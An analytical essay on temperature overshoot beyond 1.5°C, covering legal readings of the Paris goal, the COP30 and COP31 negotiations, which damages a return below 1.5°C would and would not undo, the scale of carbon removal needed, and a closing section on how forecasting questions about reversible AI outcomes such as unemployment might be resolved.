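The judges returned to the word "limiting" three paragraphs later. In the IPCC's categories, "limited overshoot" means exceeding 1.5°C by up to about 0.1°C, but UNEP now expects an overshoot of about 0.3°C at best.

Oxford's Lavanya Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, welcomes the court's emphasis on 1.5°C but finds the reasoning thin. The judges never asked whether governments had dropped "well below 2°C" in 2021 and 2023 or had only promised to take 1.5°C more seriously. Mentions of 1.5°C in the main conference decisions rose from four in 2021 to thirteen in 2025, but Rajamani finds no point when governments gave up the higher figure, and the decisions that the court relied on reaffirm both. She thinks the judges had better arguments, including the scientific evidence since 2015 that 2°C is much more harmful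 than 1.5°C. Judge Tladi made that argument in a separate declaration.

At COP30, four months after the opinion, governments repeated the whole Paris goal and did not mention the court. Rajamani suspects they want to keep "well below 2°C" as a fallback, now that warming is about to pass 1.5°C.

Her criticism is awkward for people who think returning below 1.5°C meets the goal. If she is right that the higher figure still counts, a peak of 1.7°C is easier to excuse, but so is staying at 1.7°C. If the court is right, governments have a stronger duty to bring warming back down, but exceeding 1.5°C at all looks more like a failure.

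The opinion is clearer about what each state owes. Lawyers distinguish a duty of conduct from a duty to achieve a result. A surgeon has a duty of conduct, so she must operate competently, but she does not break that duty just because the patient dies. A borrower has a duty of result and breaks it by failing to repay, however hard he tried.

States have both kinds of duty under the Paris Agreement. Each must submit a climate plan every five years, and a state that submits nothing has broken the agreement. Carrying out the plan is a duty of conduct, so a state must make its best efforts to hit its targets but need not guarantee that it will. States have less freedom over the content of their plans than some argued in court. Each plan must reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and all the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The judges called the standard of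 care "stringent", though it varies with a country's level of development and past emissions. Achieving the temperature goal is a task for all states together.

This means that a state does not break the law simply because warming passes 1.5°C, and that a return below the limit in 2090 would not excuse a state that made too little effort in 2027. The Hague District Court judged present conduct in this way in January 2026. Without needing to know what the temperature would be in 2100, it found that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully because its climate policy did not contribute fairly to limiting warming to 1.5°C.

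Enforcement is weak outside the courts. Rajamani concludes that the opinion made states' duties more precise but left oversight largely to the states themselves, and most of their 2035 targets are incompatible with 1.5°C.

### What negotiators agreed at COP30 and failed to agree at COP31

In the COP30 decision, published in the UN climate body's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (UNFCCC, 2026), governments reaffirmed the full Paris goal and resolved "to limit both the magnitude and the duration of any temperature overshoot". In the same sentence they promised to keep pursuing 1.5°C, so they treated the goal as still applying after warming exceeds it. But the paragraphs on temperature set no limit on the peak beyond the treaty's own "well below 2°C", and they give no maximum duration or return date. Governments also acknowledged that their latest plans, if fully carried out, would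 lead to 2.3–2.5°C of warming, which is too high for a credible return to 1.5°C.

A year later, negotiators at COP31 in Antalya came close to discussing a return in firmer terms. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, first collected governments' opinions. The COP31 Presidency's *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026) includes the views that the world is "still able to return" and that 1.5°C remains the "right goal". The presidency warned that the list did not show how many governments held each view.

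On 16 November the presidency published a first draft of the cover decision, the document that carries a conference's main political messages. The COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) would have had governments resolve to return warming to below 1.5°C "as early as possible within this century". It also called on developed countries to reach net-zero emissions by 2030 and net-negative emissions by 2040. Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026) reports that the draft provided for a work programme on returning from overshoot and welcomed the ICJ's opinion. However, the draft was mostly a collection of different governments' wishes, some of which had no chance of success, and the presidency said it was not meant to reflect consensus.

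The second draft of the COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), dated 19 November, had 80 paragraphs, down from 144. It kept the COP30 promise about the magnitude and duration of overshoot but dropped the pledge to return below 1.5°C. It also replaced the work programme with a single high-level dialogue at COP32 on the science of overshoot and its implications.

In the second draft, the presidency kept the first draft's expression of deep concern that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C. According to Carbon Brief's *NEW* (2026), the second draft also included a call for cooperation "to keep 1.5C within reach". These passages are consistent only if 1.5°C can still be within reach after warming has exceeded it. The draft therefore implied that returning below 1.5°C was possible and worthwhile, although it no longer included a request for governments to promise to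 do so.

Governments did not adopt a cover decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final version, the Antalya pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. In *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU and report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses on finance. They were writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and relied partly on unnamed sources. In both accounts the decisive dispute was about fossil fuels, so the collapse is weak evidence of what governments think about returning below 1.5°C.

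In Antalya, governments adopted decisions mainly on finance, adaptation, technology and help for workers as economies move away from fossil fuels. They failed to agree on the two items most closely tied to the temperature goal: the work programme on cutting emissions and the guidance for national climate plans. Both go automatically onto the agenda of the next session. The promise from COP30 still stands, but without the dialogue that might have made it more specific.

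### Where a tolerated overshoot would end

The readings and texts differ on almost everything that someone would need to know to judge a return.

| Source | Limit on the peak | Level to return to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Analytics | Well below 2°C | Below 1.5°C | None fixed |
| Du, in Völkerrechtsblog | No figure; states must prevent irreversible harm | 1.5°C | Before 2100 |
| COP30 decision, in UNFCCC | Well below 2°C; governments will "limit" the overshoot | Not stated | None |
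| First COP31 draft, by the COP31 Presidency (not adopted) | No figure; governments will "minimize" the overshoot | Below 1.5°C | As early as possible this century |

If warming peaked at 1.6°C and dropped just below 1.5°C in 2085, Climate Analytics would probably accept this as meeting the goal. Du probably would too, if states had done enough to prevent irreversible harm.

If warming peaks at 1.85°C and falls back below 1.5°C in 2095, it meets Du's deadline, but few people would describe 1.85°C as well below 2°C. A peak of 1.6°C with a return in 2115 would miss the deadline, but it could still satisfy Climate Analytics if governments had brought warming down as quickly as they could. The COP30 decision doesn't settle either case, because a government could describe both as overshoots that it had limited. Critics of overshoot object to this kind of latitude.

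Even the 1.5°C line can move when scientists revise their estimates of past warming. Between the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments, better data and methods raised the estimate by about 0.1°C, though this revision did not reflect additional warming. Climate Analytics considers what this means for the Paris goal a matter of value judgement and political guidance. The revision is as large as the full height of a "limited" overshoot, and reversing that much warming would take more than forty years at the rate of cooling in the methane example.

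The treaty's wording is a good argument against the claim that exceeding 1.5°C automatically means missing the goal. It does not show that every return meets the goal, and governments could settle which returns do only by agreeing on a peak temperature, a level to return to and a date for the return. The first COP31 draft included a level and a latest date, but three days later neither was in the paragraphs on overshoot.

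## What a return below the limit undoes and what it does not

In the Paris Agreement, governments said they were aiming for 1.5°C because this would "significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change". The temperature limit is a means to that end. If warming exceeds 1.5°C and then falls back below it, the people, places and species that governments wanted to protect may still not have recovered. Supporters of the two views disagree first about how much this matters.

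### Three worlds

Reisinger and colleagues compare a world that never exceeds 1.5°C with one that exceeds it and returns, and one that stays above it for good. They ask how much of the added risk of staying above the limit a return would avoid, and how much would remain. Cooling cannot undo the worst harm done in the meantime, because it does not bring back dead people or extinct species.

They divide climate risk into four parts. Hazard is the physical event or trend, such as a drought or a rising sea. Exposure is the people, buildings and wildlife in its way, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. The fourth part is harm from people's responses to climate change, for example when trees planted to absorb carbon dioxide displace food crops. A fall in temperature mainly affects the hazard. The other three may stay as they were at the peak, or get worse.

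In a hypothetical district of 100,000 farmers, a severe drought comes one year in ten and leaves 20% of them short of food, an average of 2,000 people a year. At the peak of an overshoot, drought comes one year in five. Families have sold animals and tools to get through earlier droughts, so each new one leaves 30% short of food, and the average rises to 6,000. Temperatures then fall and drought goes back to one year in ten, but the families are still poor and each drought still leaves 30% short of food, so the average falls only to 3,000. The drought hazard is back to its original level, but the risk is 50% higher than it would have been without the overshoot, and half what it would be if warming had stayed at its peak.

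### Four illustrations

Reisinger and colleagues sketch four cases of this kind. They stress that these are conceptual illustrations, not projections, because there is too little evidence to project risk after an overshoot. In each case they make all four parts of risk equal in a world that never exceeds 1.5°C, then show how each part might differ after a return below the limit.

Their first case, drought and malnutrition, is much like that of the invented district. The hazard declines only partly, while repeated crop failures stunt children's growth and deepen rural poverty. Climate Foresight's *Climate u-turn?* adds that degraded land can keep exposure high and that malnutrition weakens the institutions that would help people recover.

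With coastal flooding, the hazard itself keeps growing after temperatures fall, because the sea continues to rise. This can increase exposure and vulnerability too.

Returning to 1.5°C does some damage itself, even when the climate hazard declines fully. People lower the temperature partly by planting forests and energy crops over large areas to remove carbon, which takes land from ecosystems that the warm decades have already weakened.

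Heat deaths are the only case in which risk ends up lower than if warming had never exceeded 1.5°C. Governments respond to hot decades by setting up warning systems, improving buildings and providing cooling, and these protections remain after the heat declines. But people could have taken the same measures in a world that stayed below 1.5°C, so the lower risk is a result of the overshoot only if they would not have acted without it. Even with the overshoot, they may do too little. Reisinger and colleagues judge adaptation so far to be insufficient and fear that a focus on reversing warming could divert money from it.

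Returning to safety later would also not make up for the deaths that happened before then. Carrier Management (2026) reports that researchers have linked Europe's five heatwaves in the summer of 2026 to tens of thousands of excess deaths.

### Effects that reverse, at once or after a lag

Some physical and biological effects of an overshoot reverse along with the temperature, some reverse after a lag, some keep growing but more slowly, and some are permanent.

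Heat on land is the clearest example of an effect that reverses when global temperature falls. *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* (Dodds, Vaughan and Hayman, 2024) uses a British climate model to simulate a path that peaks at 1.9°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. In the middle of the century, land is widely hotter than on a path that never exceeds 1.5°C, but the difference is gone by 2100. Rainfall recovers less consistently, and the overshoot could leave the Sahel and the Indian monsoon region drier in the long term.

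Regional temperatures may not always recover so well either. In two other climate models, temperatures around the North Atlantic still differed from those in a world without overshoot long after the global average had come back down from much larger overshoots of about 1.5°C.

Arctic sea ice recovers with a lag of years to decades. In the British simulations, it had started to return by 2100. Ecosystems may need decades to centuries, if they recover at all.

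Mountain glaciers take longer still. If warming peaks at 3°C and then returns to 1.5°C, they lose 11% more mass by 2500 than if it had never exceeded 1.5°C. Some of them regrow, but a growing glacier stores water as ice that would otherwise run into rivers, so people downstream get less than if the glacier had stayed small. Lilian Schuster, who calls this effect "trough water", told Euronews (2025) that it will occur after 2100 in roughly half of the river basins her team examined.

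### Effects that keep growing

Seas keep rising for centuries after the air stops warming, because the deep ocean absorbs heat and expands slowly, and land ice melts slowly. A fall in temperature slows the rise but does not reverse it for thousands of years.

Projections show the sea rising about 80 cm by 2300 without an overshoot. Every 100 years above 1.5°C adds about 40 cm on a central estimate, so a 50-year overshoot would add about 20 cm. In the worst cases, the total could be around three times the central estimate. If temperatures fall by 0.03–0.04°C per decade after the peak, the sea rises about 40 cm less by 2300 than if they stay at the peak. The modelled paths all cool at a similar rate, so these figures may not apply to much faster or slower returns.

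Thawing permafrost also continues to release carbon after temperatures fall. Some of the ground may freeze again, but the lost carbon built up too slowly to be replaced on a human timescale. The effect on temperature is small, with thawing permafrost and drying peat together adding about 0.02°C by 2300 for every 100 years of overshoot.

Dickau, Zickfeld and Matthews (2026), in *Irreversible climate changes driven by degree-years of temperature overshoot*, looked for a single measure that would predict slow changes like these. According to *The Climate Keeps Receipts*, their own account of the work, they ran nearly 200 simulations and kept 42 pairs in which an overshoot path returned to the temperature of its baseline path before 2100. The extra ocean warming remaining after an overshoot rose linearly with degree-years, the height of the overshoot multiplied by its length. The peak temperature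 made little difference for a given number of degree-years. The same was true of the extra sea-level rise caused by water expanding as it warms.

So a short, high overshoot can do less of this damage than a long, low one. Twenty years at 0.3°C above the limit add up to 6 degree-years, while fifty years at 0.2°C add up to 10. But the result comes from one fairly simple climate model and covers only slow processes.

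### Effects that are permanent

Extinctions and deaths are permanent. Dodds and colleagues rate the risk of species loss as moderate at 1.5°C and high or very high at 2°C. They expect insects, on which many ecosystems depend, to reach their limits before plants and vertebrates do.

Some larger changes can also become permanent, but only if warming lasts long enough. A tipping element is a part of the climate system with a threshold, or tipping point, beyond which change feeds on itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Crossing the threshold starts this process, which then takes time to complete. *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of each element's threshold and how long it takes to tip.

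| Tipping element | Tipping point, with range | Years to tip, with range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C (1.0–1.5) | 10 |
| North Atlantic subpolar gyre, an ocean current system | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | 10 (5–50) |
| Mountain glaciers | 2.0°C (1.5–3.0) | 200 (50–1,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |

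Coral reefs have almost no chance of surviving an overshoot, because they are probably past their tipping point already and respond to warming within about a decade. Ritchie and colleagues cite estimates that 70–90% of reefs would be lost at 1.5°C and 99% at 2°C. Most of the loss would therefore happen even if warming stopped at 1.5°C, but an overshoot threatens the 10–30% of reefs that might otherwise survive.

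The ice sheets may also have thresholds close to 1.5°C, but they respond so slowly that a brief overshoot could end before they tip. Ritchie and colleagues estimate that if warming stops at 1.5°C, it is about as likely as not that three elements will tip. If it stops at 2°C, the number is five. If it peaks at 2°C and returns to 1.5°C within 100 years, the number is again three.

By that count, returning below the limit makes up the whole difference, a better result than the coral figures might suggest. But the count is crude. "About as likely as not" covers any probability from 33% to 66%, so two paths with the same count can carry different risks. Losing a reef system also counts the same as losing an ice sheet.

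Returning to 1.5°C may also not be enough to stop the two ice sheets from melting, because each could have a tipping point below that level. Losing both would raise the sea by about ten metres. Ritchie and colleagues therefore want warming to fall below 1°C in the long term.

### Whether the peak or the duration matters more

Ritchie and colleagues use a mathematical rule for how long a system can stay past its tipping point. If the peak is twice as far above the tipping point, the system can spend only a quarter as long above it for the same risk. For example, if a system has a 1% chance of tipping after 100 years with a peak 0.1°C above its tipping point, it reaches the same risk after 25 years with a peak 0.2°C above.

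Debra Roberts asked how ten years at 0.2°C above the limit compares with twenty years at 0.1°C. For ocean warming, the two do roughly the same harm because their degree-years are equal. For an element with a tipping point at exactly 1.5°C, the hotter decade is more dangerous. By the rule of four, it carries as much risk as forty years at 0.1°C.

Specialists disagree about whether the height or the length of an overshoot matters more. Fortune (2026), reporting on UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot*, ranks the height of the peak above the time spent over the limit. Norman Steinert, who led the tipping review with Ritchie and Nico Wunderling, says in The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points* that keeping the overshoot short is arguably even more important. The review's rule seems to favour lowering the peak, because halving the excess allows four times as long above the threshold, while halving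 the time allows an excess only about 40% higher. Steinert's view makes more sense for the ice sheets, which can survive a fairly high peak if it is short.

The disagreement has little practical effect today, because cutting emissions quickly reduces both the peak and the duration.

However, speed can itself be dangerous. In a simple model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, some fast overshoots are more likely to cause a collapse than slower ones. A very rapid return might therefore carry risks that neither degree-years nor the rule of four accounts for.

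### When the temperature recovers but people do not

None of these physical categories determines what happens to people. *Climate overshoot legacy* (Byers, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) criticises debates about overshoot for confusing the recovery of the climate with the recovery of societies. It distinguishes whether the hazard recedes from whether the people it hit get back to where they were. Drought may recede while a family that sold its land remains landless, just as an unemployment rate can recover while some workers who lost their jobs never regain their old pay.

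What a return below the limit does not undo depends heavily on wealth and institutions. Byers and colleagues argue that vulnerability lowers the threshold for permanent loss, so an overshoot that one country can manage may ruin people in another. Their conference abstract sets out a framework but gives no figures for how many people would suffer permanent losses. The number could be large, since Reisinger and colleagues estimate that 3.3–3.6 billion people live in highly vulnerable conditions.

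People also adapt in ways they will not reverse. The Tyndall Centre's *Limiting Overshoot* (2026), an article on the UNEP report, warns that many communities may have to move or change how they earn a living even if warming returns below 1.5°C. A village that moves inland in 2050 is unlikely to move back in 2090, even if the global average temperature has fallen by then.

### Worse than staying below, better than staying above

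Reisinger and colleagues conclude that overshooting 1.5°C and then returning does more harm than never exceeding it, but less than exceeding it permanently. In a graphic from its report, which Eos reproduces, UNEP likewise describes a world that returns to 1.5°C as not safe, but better than one that remains above it.

A temporary overshoot looks like a loss compared with never exceeding the limit, and like a gain compared with staying at the peak. In the invented district, 3,000 people a year go hungry after the return, which is 1,000 more than in the first case and 3,000 fewer than in the second. People who say governments have missed the goal are making the first comparison, and people who say a return still meets it are closer to making the second.

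Both comparisons are legitimate, but for different purposes. Someone judging what governments did after 2015 should compare the result with staying below 1.5°C, because that is what governments promised to pursue. A minister in 2055, with warming at its peak, can only choose between bringing temperatures down and leaving them where they are. The benefits of returning do not excuse the earlier delay. Permanent losses are also not a reason to stay above the limit, because returning would prevent further losses.

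An economic analysis by Dodds and colleagues finds that paths peaking at 1.6°C, 1.8°C and 1.9°C all cost the world more than staying below 1.5°C. Overshoot is cheaper only if one assumes very low climate damage, gives no value to cleaner air and heavily discounts the welfare of future generations. This is a good argument for having cut emissions sooner, but it does little to settle whether a world already at 1.9°C should pay to come back.

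Reisinger and colleagues expect climate risks to be lower in most cases after a return than if warming stays high. But they see no single answer to whether peaking at 1.7°C and returning to 1.5°C is better than stabilising at 1.7°C. Removing the extra carbon dioxide would take land and money, possibly from people who would not benefit from the cooler climate.

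## Whether a return can be counted before it happens

A return below 1.5°C helps people only if it happens, and nobody will know for decades whether it will. The two camps' second disagreement is over whether to count it in advance. People who say governments have missed the Paris goal are judging by warming above 1.5°C, which is almost certain, while those who say a return still meets the goal are relying on something that might happen around the end of the century.

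The IPCC avoids this problem because it categorizes modelled pathways that already run to 2100, so it knows how each one ends before labelling it. Nobody knows this about the real climate. If long-term warming passed 1.5°C in 2030, nobody could tell then whether it would fall back below that level in 2085 or never return.

*Limiting the Magnitude and Duration of Overshoot Beyond 1.5°C*, a summary of *Limiting Overshoot* published by the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, reports that UNEP, like the IPCC, counts the decline in temperature as part of an overshoot. By this definition, anyone who says in 2035 that the world is in overshoot is forecasting that the temperature will come back down. The accurate description would be "exceeded, return pending". Similarly, a librarian can record an overdue book as returned late, rather than lost, only after the borrower brings it back.

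Averaging makes the wait longer. A 20-year average centred on 2030 needs readings up to about 2040, and one centred on 2095 needs readings up to about 2105. A return in 2095 would meet a 2100 deadline, but nobody could confirm it by then without forecasts for the missing years.

### What UNEP expects

UNEP expects warming to pass 1.5°C within the next few years. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), Climate Action Tracker's independent assessment of government policies, puts the crossing at around 2030. In UNEP's most optimistic September scenario, warming peaks at 1.8°C around mid-century. According to Argus Media, keeping to that peak would require countries to carry out all their climate plans and meet their net-zero targets.

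Al-Monitor (2026) reports warming of 1.5°C at the end of the century in that scenario, while The Irish Times reports 1.6°C. The path is an overshoot if the level is 1.5°C, but at 1.6°C it has not returned by 2100 and, with that deadline, counts as permanent exceedance. The two outlets may have been quoting figures for different probabilities. If a path has a 50% chance of being at or below 1.5°C in 2100, the level it has a 66% chance of staying below must be somewhat higher.

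UNEP published newer figures in October, in its annual report on the gap between countries' pledges and the Paris goal. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the executive summary. Even UNEP's "lowest possible" overshoot scenario, in which governments do everything UNEP considers feasible, has a 66% chance of keeping the peak to 1.7–1.8°C and only about a 50% chance of bringing warming to 1.5°C or lower by 2100.

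Governments may well not follow this scenario. It assumes strict cuts from 2025, but emissions that year were about the same as in 2024. Suppose a forecaster gives governments a one-in-five chance of following it and thinks that no other path leads to a return by 2100. Since the scenario would have a 50% chance of a return even if governments followed it, the overall chance is only 10%.

| Projection | Peak | Level in 2100 |
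|---|---|---|
| UNEP, September: countries carry out all plans and net-zero targets | 1.8°C | 1.5°C (Al-Monitor) or 1.6°C (The Irish Times) |
| UNEP, October: lowest possible overshoot | 1.7–1.8°C, with a 66% chance | 1.5°C or lower, with about a 50% chance |
| Climate Action Tracker, November: rapid cuts in line with Paris | About 1.7°C | Below 1.5°C, ideally 1.2–1.3°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November: countries carry out every pledge | Not stated | 1.9°C |

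Estimates of warming if governments keep all their promises also differ. Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the October report, gives 2.1°C. He attributes the worsening since UNEP's 2025 report mainly to the United States abandoning climate policies. Climate Action Tracker estimates 1.9°C in 2100 and concludes that warming in this case would exceed 1.5°C permanently. The estimates come from different methods, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2°C may not mean much.

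### What a return takes

When carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, temperatures roughly level off. The oceans are still warming in response to past emissions, but they are also still absorbing carbon dioxide, and the two effects approximately cancel out. Lowering temperatures from there requires net removal, which means removing more carbon dioxide than people emit. If people remove 10 billion tonnes in a year and emit 12 billion, they are still adding 2 billion.

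AR6's best estimate is that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.45°C of warming. At that rate, cooling by 0.3°C, from 1.8°C to 1.5°C, would require people to remove about 670 billion tonnes more than they emit. By UNEP's October figures, five more years of emissions at the current level would add around 200 billion tonnes and 0.1°C, which implies 600 billion tonnes for 0.3°C, or fifteen years of current emissions.

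Removing 670 billion tonnes at a net 10 billion tonnes a year would take 67 years, so if warming peaked in 2050, it would return to 1.5°C in about 2117. To get there by 2100, people would have to remove a net average of more than 13 billion tonnes a year, about a third of what they now emit. They could not start at that rate. If net removal grew steadily from zero in 2050, it would have to reach 27 billion tonnes a year by 2100.

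UNEP's own figure is much lower, at roughly 320 billion tonnes for the lowest possible overshoot. Part of the difference arises because UNEP gives warming a 66% chance of staying within its peak of 1.7–1.8°C, but only about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), from a European research partnership, puts the lowest peak at about 1.7°C with 50% likelihood. With 50% likelihood used for both the peak and the return, the fall is about 0.2°C, which takes 400–450 billion tonnes. Methane cuts could plausibly account for the remaining difference. A government that wanted better than even odds of returning would have to plan for more than 320 billion tonnes.

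This arithmetic assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting a tonne warms it. That may be slightly wrong, because when people remove carbon dioxide from the air, the oceans release some of what they have absorbed. *An inter-model assessment of the role of direct air capture* cites simulations in which people remove 491 billion tonnes and the oceans release 51 billion tonnes if the removal takes 30 years, or 95 billion if it takes 10. The estimate of 0.45°C already accounts for what the oceans absorb while emissions are positive, but scientists are less sure that it applies equally well to removal.

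Methods other than planting and restoring forests now remove about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024). A rate of 10 billion tonnes a year is 5,000 times as much. Forests remove far more than these newer methods, but today's total removal does not lower the temperature because people still emit much more than they remove.

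*Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (2026), a chapter in a regular survey of carbon dioxide removal, finds that every scenario it counts as consistent with the Paris Agreement expands both forest-based and newer methods by a billion tonnes or more in 2050. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that removal technologies would have to spread faster than solar power has. Even then, the first few billion tonnes would mostly cancel out hard-to-eliminate emissions, such as those from farming or aviation.

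### The case against counting on it

Schleussner and colleagues argue that researchers and governments are overconfident about returning below 1.5°C, partly because they focus on central estimates. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond to a given amount of carbon dioxide, so the same emissions could require very different amounts of removal.

To show this, they took a pathway that reaches net-zero carbon dioxide in 2060 and peaks close to 1.5°C on a median estimate. In the median case, it needs no net removal. They ran it through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each with different settings consistent with the IPCC's assessment. For every version in which warming was above 1.5°C in 2060, they calculated how much carbon dioxide people would have to remove to be back at 1.5°C in 2100. For example, if a version reaches 1.7°C and cools by 0.5°C per 1,000 billion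 tonnes removed, people would have to remove 400 billion tonnes.

The middle half of the results ran from 0 to 400 billion tonnes, or up to 10 billion a year after 2060. In a quarter of the versions, people would need at least 400 billion tonnes of net removal for a pathway that seemed to need none. Most of this removal was needed because temperatures rose faster than expected before net zero. But temperatures might also keep rising after net zero if the two ocean effects do not cancel out, and offsetting that rise alone could take up to 200 billion tonnes of removal by 2100.

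A government could therefore keep every promise and still fail to bring warming back in time. Schleussner and colleagues want countries to build enough reserve capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected. If it doesn't, countries could use the same capacity to bring temperatures down further.

Schleussner and colleagues doubt that countries can supply this much carbon removal. Companies have little reason to invest without policy support, the newer technologies may not work at scale, and the public may object. Even if engineers solved the technical problems, large removal projects would compete for land with food and wildlife. They think several hundred billion tonnes of removal might just be possible within sustainable limits, but this would leave little for other uses. A country that plans to use removal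 to offset avoidable emissions would use up capacity that it may later need as a reserve.

Underground storage for carbon dioxide could also run short. *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* notes that most scenarios already inject carbon dioxide faster than some studies consider feasible. The scenarios it examines leave out the several hundred billion tonnes of extra storage that a more sensitive climate could require.

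The exact numbers are less certain than the general argument. Simple climate models have been calibrated with little data on how the planet responds to net removal, and they may miss sudden carbon losses from forests or thawing ground. The pathway is also out of date, since UNEP no longer considers a median peak near 1.5°C possible. A higher peak makes the problem worse, because people would need the reserve on top of the removal UNEP already expects.

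Schleussner and colleagues conclude that we cannot be confident of bringing temperatures down within the timescales people now expect. This matters less for planning a sea wall or a hospital, because even if an effect of warming were almost fully reversible, planners might need to look 50 years ahead or more before the prospect of a return changed what they should build today. The EU's adaptation strategy covers only three decades. Designing for the peak will be right for most of the period planners care about, whether or not temperatures later fall.

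### Why return can still be a goal

UNEP does not claim that a return is likely. As quoted in Eos, it describes the path as by no means "acceptable or preferred" but "simply the best remaining option". WRI, an environmental research organisation, likewise stresses in its *Statement* (2026) that countries can still bring temperatures back down if they cut emissions aggressively, expand carbon removal and go beyond net zero.

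People can sensibly pursue a goal they will probably miss. A patient with a 30% chance of recovery still has good reason to take the treatment, but her family should not spend money on the assumption that she will be back at work. UNEP uses the return to 1.5°C as a goal that determines how fast governments should cut emissions, and those cuts would reduce harm even if warming never fell below 1.5°C again. A government that approves a new coal mine because someone will remove the carbon later is relying on the return to happen.

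Schleussner and colleagues give advice closer to UNEP's than their paper's title suggests. They regard bringing warming back below 1.5°C as part of meeting the Paris goal. But they distinguish pathways that deliberately let warming exceed 1.5°C, on the assumption that people can reverse it, from "enhanced protection" pathways, which keep the peak as low as possible and then lower temperatures gradually. Enhanced protection pathways typically do not guarantee a particular temperature by the end of the scenario, so a government can follow one without knowing whether a return by 2100 is possible.

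UNEP has also tried to make its scenarios more believable. Rogelj explains that in the new ones, near-term growth in wind, solar, nuclear power and carbon storage has to match current trends and planned projects. The scenarios also limit bioenergy and include safeguards for food and wildlife. These checks make a scenario less likely to depend on something physically or economically absurd, but they don't show whether governments will do what it requires.

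On the day UNEP published the October report, *Climate* (2026), from the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), called the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable" in its headline. UNEP, however, considers its lowest-overshoot scenario to be in line with the Paris Agreement. "Viable" is ambiguous here, because returning to 1.5°C may still be viable even though staying below it is not.

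### What could support a provisional judgment

People can judge how likely a return is well before 2100, and emissions provide the earliest evidence. In UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario, greenhouse gas emissions are 45% below 2025 levels by 2035 and 69% below them by 2040. Carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around 2050, about when temperatures peak. If emissions in 2035 had fallen by only 15%, the most that current pledges would achieve, a return by 2100 would already look very unlikely.

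So far the evidence for a return is poor. UNEP estimates 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, 0.1 billion less than the year before, but the uncertainty is 5.5 billion in either direction. The decline came from land use, including fewer wildfires, while emissions from fossil fuels rose.

Apparent progress can be an illusion if the benchmark changes. The gap in 2035 between countries' pledges and UNEP's 1.5°C scenario is now 16 billion tonnes, but it would have been 25 billion against the scenario UNEP used a year earlier. Rogelj points out that the gap shrank because the benchmark got worse, with pathways that now peak at 1.7–1.8°C instead of about 1.6°C.

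Net-negative targets are weaker evidence, because a government can announce one without acting on it. Their absence is more informative. Geden and Reisinger argue in *Returning to 1.5°C requires net-negative emissions targets* that a return takes sustained net-negative emissions of carbon dioxide, and possibly of all greenhouse gases together, yet hardly any country has stated this as a goal. Working carbon removal facilities would be better evidence than targets, provided the carbon stays stored. Fire, drought and pests, for example, can release carbon stored in forests.

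Official totals could also overstate removal. Countries count much of the carbon their forests absorb naturally as their own removal, but climate modellers do not. Schleussner and colleagues put the difference at about 4–7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Governments could therefore report net removal of 5 billion tonnes a year while, by the modellers' count, net removal was almost zero and temperatures were staying level.

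By 2060, observers could estimate fairly well whether warming would return to 1.5°C by 2100. Suppose warming has peaked at 1.75°C and modellers estimate net removal at 6 billion tonnes a year. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, warming would fall by about 0.03°C per decade, to roughly 1.64°C in 2100, and would not return to 1.5°C until the 2150s. The status would still be "return pending", but with a 2100 deadline the sensible forecast would be permanent exceedance. If net removal had already reached 14 billion tonnes a year and looked likely to continue, a return by 2100 would be plausible.

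People can usually rule out a timely return long before they can confirm one. Almost no pathway in the AR6 scenarios exceeded 1.9°C and still came back to 1.5°C by 2100, so if warming peaked at 2.1°C, people could almost rule out a return by 2100 decades in advance. Sam Dean, a climate scientist at Earth Sciences New Zealand, says in Science Media Centre's *UN Environment Programme* that staying below 2°C already looks unlikely. A low peak would not confirm a return, because people would still have to keep removing carbon for decades, and a later government could stop paying for it.

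## Two outcomes or three in forecasting questions about AI

"Return pending" accurately describes a world above 1.5°C, but someone eventually has to settle a forecasting question. AI outcomes that can reverse raise the same problem. Suppose AI takes over much of the work in call centres, and unemployment among people who worked there climbs from 5% to 14%, then falls to 6% as they find other jobs. A touch question, on whether unemployment ever reaches 10%, resolves yes, while an end-date question, on whether it is at least 10% after the fall, resolves no.

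An author who expects a path like this could keep two outcomes, crossed and not crossed, or add a third, crossed and recovered. They could also drop the outcomes and ask how high the rate will peak, how long it will stay above 10% and where it will end up. Researchers have debated similar choices in geopolitics and finance, but their arguments need some adapting because they were not about reversible AI outcomes.

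### The case for two outcomes

Two-outcome questions can resolve quickly. If unemployment among call-centre workers passes 10% in March 2028, a question about whether it will cross that threshold resolves as soon as the figure is published, and forecasters learn who was right. A three-outcome question, which also covers recovery, might stay open until 2031.

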